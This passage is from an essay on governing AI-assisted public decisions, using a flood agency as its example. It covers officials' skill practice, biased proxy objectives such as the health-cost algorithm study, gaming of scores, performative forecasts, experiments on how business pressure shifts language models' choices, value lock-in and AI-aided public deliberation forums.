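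Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they landed by hand than total experience. But pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways. A rule about takeoffs and landings also doesn't determine how much of each flight the autopilot handles. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

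A ministry that counts signatures could overestimate how much practice its officials get at making decisions. If officials read the AI's recommendation, discuss it for an hour and approve it, they have met a requirement to deliberate but may have practised very little. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's later unaided performance depended more on how much independent reasoning they had kept doing than on how often they had asked for help. This is another reason for officials to reach their own answers before they see the AI's.

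They can do this without giving up the AI's accuracy. Suppose the software judges 95% of the flood agency's 400 proposals correctly and the engineers, working alone, judge 80% correctly. Leaving all 400 to the engineers would add about 60 mistakes a year, while leaving them a random 20 would add about three. If the engineers judge those 20 as an exercise and record their answers, and the agency then uses the software's answers, the exercise adds no mistakes and takes only the engineers' time.

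However, practising on copies of old files may not keep people as alert as making real decisions, and it doesn't keep them in charge, which is part of why Sahoo wants deliberation. A legislature that wants both could leave real decisions to people when the main disagreement is about values, such as whether to protect a village or move it, and use exercises for technical judgements where the AI is clearly more accurate.

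Flood engineers also get far less feedback than pilots, who know within seconds whether a landing was good. Practice without feedback can make people more confident without making them better. To provide feedback, the agency could have engineers practice on past proposals whose results are known, or on trial files with planted errors.

Such tests have to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that testing staff on 100 files with errors and 100 without would show whether they were far below a required standard, but would not reliably detect a decline over a single period. An agency with only a handful of engineers would have to pool its engineers' results over several years or share a test with other agencies.

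Aviation rules work partly because a pilot who doesn't meet them can't fly. A government could enforce its own rule similarly by barring a department from delegating more decisions of a given kind once its staff fail the unaided test. But ministers would be tempted to waive the rule whenever the software was working well, which is also when staff would get the least practice.

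## What the system is told to maximise, and whether it can be changed

An engineer who stays in practice can catch software that ranks flood schemes wrongly, but she may not notice when it ranks them by the wrong measure. Any system that ranks proposals needs an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise. Software can't measure protection directly, so an agency that wants to protect people from floods has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for protection.

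Insurance claims cover only insured flood damage, but they are a tempting proxy for all of it because insurers record them to the dollar. Suppose floods do $10 million of damage a year in each of two valleys, but owners have insured 80% of the property in the first and 20% in the second. Claims come to $8 million and $2 million. Software that ranks the valleys by forecast claims will treat the first as four times as urgent, even if its forecasts are perfect.

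### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of this error comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

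The software did not use race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients who only just qualified for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

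Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which no hospital would know in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new algorithms on the same kind of data and changed only what the algorithms predicted.

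| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people at each score.

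The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It worked with the researchers to make the software predict a mixture of health and cost, and one measure of the bias fell by 84%. The company planned to use the results in a later version. The reduction was in scores on past data, and the study did not measure whether more Black patients received extra care.

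More data would not necessarily have helped. If the software also had data on how far each patient lived from a hospital, it might predict costs better, because people who live far away tend to use less care. But it would then give those people lower scores, however ill they were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same programme to study how the choice of inputs matters when spending is used as a proxy for need.

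### When people learn how to score well

A proxy can also get worse after an institution starts using it, because people change their behaviour to score well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who learns that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms before leaving hospital.

In Colombia, the government used a poverty score to decide which households could receive social benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that a suspicious number of households began to score just inside the eligibility limit at about the time local officials received the formula. The pattern was stronger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using the scores to win votes.

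If a flood agency ranks towns by expected damage, a council could raise its score by allowing more houses on the flood plain. This would be worse than filing false reports, because it would increase the damage the agency is trying to reduce. The agency could prevent this by counting only buildings that existed before a fixed date. Keeping the formula secret would also make gaming harder, but then a town with a low score could not tell whether the agency had made a mistake.

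### When a forecast changes the event

Forecasts can alter what they predict even if nobody is trying to cheat. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*.

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a model of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa that projected what would happen if the disease kept spreading at the same rate. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* describes a forecast from that period of 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The whole epidemic had fewer than 29,000 cases. The CDC's own account, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits its model with making the international response faster and larger.

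If the CDC is right, the forecast helped prevent the outcome it predicted, and would get a worse score on an ordinary measure of accuracy as a result. But the CDC was judging its own work, and the forecast may have been too high anyway. The epidemic slowed sooner than expected while most people were still susceptible, possibly because some people were much more exposed to the virus than others. The forecast's effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same epidemic without it.

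A forecaster could allow for the public's reaction to a forecast. Suppose 60% of homes in a valley would be damaged without a warning. Residents respond to a published forecast by putting up barriers, so the share damaged falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 points in the forecast.

| Published forecast | Homes damaged |
|---|---|
| 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% |

Only the 40% forecast comes true. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how repeated updating can find it. If the agency starts at 60% and uses each year's result as the next year's forecast, it will publish 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. This works only if people don't respond too strongly to the forecast.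 If damage fell by 12 points for every 10-point rise in the forecast, the forecasts would swing further each year above and below the value that would come true.

A forecast of 80% would halve the damage, though, so the accurate forecast of 40% is not the most protective one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that forecasts which shape events can be well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things happen, without being desirable. A system told to maximise accuracy would publish 40%, while one told to minimise damage would exaggerate, at least until residents stopped believing it. The agency could avoid this choice by publishing both the damage expected if nobody acts and the damage expected if residents prepare, although the second requires a causal forecast.

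Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a scarce life-support treatment to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model puts some transplant patients below that line, more of them die without the treatment, and their deaths appear to confirm the model. Even if the treatment improves enough to save such patients, the hospital never finds out. Similarly, a town that is refused a flood wall may lose businesses and residents, which lowers the value of its property, so next year's software ranks the town even lower.

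These examples don't show how common the problem is. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), the evidence that public forecasts change outcomes is strongest in finance, and the effect is hard to isolate in politics. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes a shortage of realistic datasets. Some forecasts seem to change very little. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wisconsin scored schoolchildren on their risk of dropping out, and that an observational study found the scores had weak or no effect on how the children did.

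### What a vendor's training leaves open

An institution that uses a language model sets part of the model's objective by writing instructions, but the vendor's alignment training limits how much those instructions can change its answers. Park's experiments, published in March 2026, tested that limit in four models.

Each of the 20 business scenarios offered two defensible options, one that matched values vendors train for, such as safety or honesty, and one that served the company's commercial aims. In one scenario, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park asked each question neutrally and then with three kinds of pressure towards the commercial option: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Each model answered every version 50 times.

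| Model | Scenarios where it favoured the vendor-style option when asked neutrally | How often pressure reversed that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% (20 of 30) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% (5 of 57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% (15 of 60) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% (1 of 60) |

The two Llama models share the same design, so the difference between them shows the effect of the later training. The choice of vendor also mattered in scenarios about harm to outsiders, where pressure reversed GPT's choice in seven of nine cases and Claude's in one. Neither commercial model changed its choice in any scenario about physical safety or honesty.

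Park's ranking experiment covered five groups and eight business decisions. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. The rankings were about as lopsided as before, so the training had not made the model more neutral.

Park concludes that better prompts can't solve the problem, which goes further than the evidence. The models were small, and the pressure was only a line or two of text. Telling a model that the company is near bankruptcy is also different from instructing it to rank projects by a stated rule. A good human adviser might recommend stopping the contaminated production line under all four conditions. The results don't show that a model wouldn't follow a flood agency's criterion, but they give the agency reason to test whether it will, for example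 by asking it to rank the same schemes first by lives protected and then by property saved.

### The argument for value lock-in

*Value lock-in* occurs when a system keeps its objectives after people's values have changed. Sahoo argues that AI will make it permanent. People can never write down everything they care about, so any objective written in 2026 will leave out things that later generations consider important. Sahoo's example is the possible suffering of digital minds. In Sahoo's account, AI systems will still be pursuing the old objective in 2050, and institutions will have lost the ability to contest it.

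Sahoo projects that systems nobody can contest would lead to 68% "welfare divergence" by 2050, and that forums in which people regularly discuss their values would reduce it to 25%. Both figures appear only in a chart caption. The paper does not define welfare divergence, give an equation for how values change or cite any data for the chart. Its two main equations deal with institutional capacity and delegation. The percentages therefore illustrate what Sahoo expects, and are not evidence of how large the problem would be or how much forums would help.

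The argument doesn't depend on those figures, but there are good replies to it. One is that institutions already lock in old values without AI. In the early 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, set a poverty line at about three times the cost of a basic diet, because families then spent roughly a third of their income on food. Food now takes a much smaller share, but the official poverty measure still uses that line, adjusted for inflation. Budgets also preserve old priorities whenever a programme gets slightly more than it got last year.

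Software can be easier to change than a law, which a legislature could take years to amend. The maker of the health-care algorithm could keep its data and training process and replace only the quantity it predicted. With a language model, an agency may need to rewrite just one sentence of the model's instructions to switch from ranking by property saved to ranking by lives protected, and it can see the new ranking the same day.

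But somebody first has to notice that the objective is wrong. Predicting cost was standard across the health-care industry, and an evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted it. The software worked by that measure, and outside researchers found the bias when they obtained the scores together with patients' medical records. An institution that checks a system only against the system's own objective could keep a bad objective for decades, even if it would be easy to replace.

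### Who may change the objective

A criterion that is easy to change also carries a risk. An official or contractor could change the flood agency's criterion without anyone outside the office knowing, whereas a legislature votes in public. In the American grant cancellations, a short question to ChatGPT replaced the endowment's usual standard of scholarly merit.

Park separates three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, the organisation writes its standing instructions, and individual users ask the questions. An organisation can't undo the vendor's training in a commercial model, but the vendor can change it in an update. An update could therefore shift the flood agency's priorities without anyone there deciding to, which is the opposite of lock-in. Park recommends repeating the tests after each update and negotiating contractual rights over how the vendor trains the model. A small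 agency may lack the bargaining power to get those rights. Running an open model on its own computers would give it more control, if it could afford the staff.

Institutions may not want control over a system's objective. Park suggests they might hand over their most contentious trade-offs because the vendor's training settles them. A minister who doesn't want to choose between a rich town and a poor one can say the software chose. Park has no data on how often this happens, but where it does, officials would have a reason to leave the objective alone even when they could change it.

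For public spending, the legislature or an accountable minister should set the system's main criterion, and the agency should publish it with a record of every change and who approved it. Staff could still correct technical details, such as how the software estimates water depth in a cellar. An expiry date would help keep the criterion from going unnoticed, because if it lapsed after five years, somebody would have to defend it or choose another.

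### Asking the public

To address lock-in, Sahoo proposes "nested value forums", in which different regions, sectors and generations keep discussing what they want from the systems that govern them. AI would supply information and point out implications, but people would do the deliberating.

The best-known test of AI in such discussions used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts predicted to have the most support, collected members' criticisms of the one the group ranked highest,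 and revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI would beat a skilled mediator. The discussions did not control a budget, and people may compromise more readily when they have nothing at stake.

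The Habermas Machine itself maximises predicted approval, and a vague statement can win approval by avoiding the disagreement. Nearly everyone in a river basin could endorse "protect homes fairly", but the flood agency couldn't use it to rank 400 proposals. To choose between two criteria, a forum would need to see the list of schemes each one produces and which towns would lose their flood walls.

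Later projects have involved many more people. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for its future and voted on one another's ideas online, and AI tools from Google helped to summarise the results. The project found many points of agreement at low cost. But the participants were self-selected, and officials were free to ignore them. Like any other public consultation, an open website can also be flooded with machine-written submissions. Inviting residents by lottery would reduce self-selection and machine-written submissions, but fewer people would be heard.

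In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil*, Sónia Gonçalves (2014) studied cities that used participatory budgeting, which lets residents help decide how to spend part of the municipal budget, between 1990 and 2004. These cities spent a larger share on sanitation and health, and their infant mortality fell. They had chosen to adopt the reform, so other differences may explain some of the result, and no AI was involved. Still, the study is better evidence that public deliberation can change spending than any experiment in which participants only agree on a statement.

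A forum without such power could make matters worse. Sahoo warns that formal channels for objections can make a system look legitimate even if objections almost never succeed. The flood agency could guard against this by convening a forum before its criterion expires and sending the forum's proposed criterion to the legislature, which would have to adopt it or vote publicly to keep the old one.
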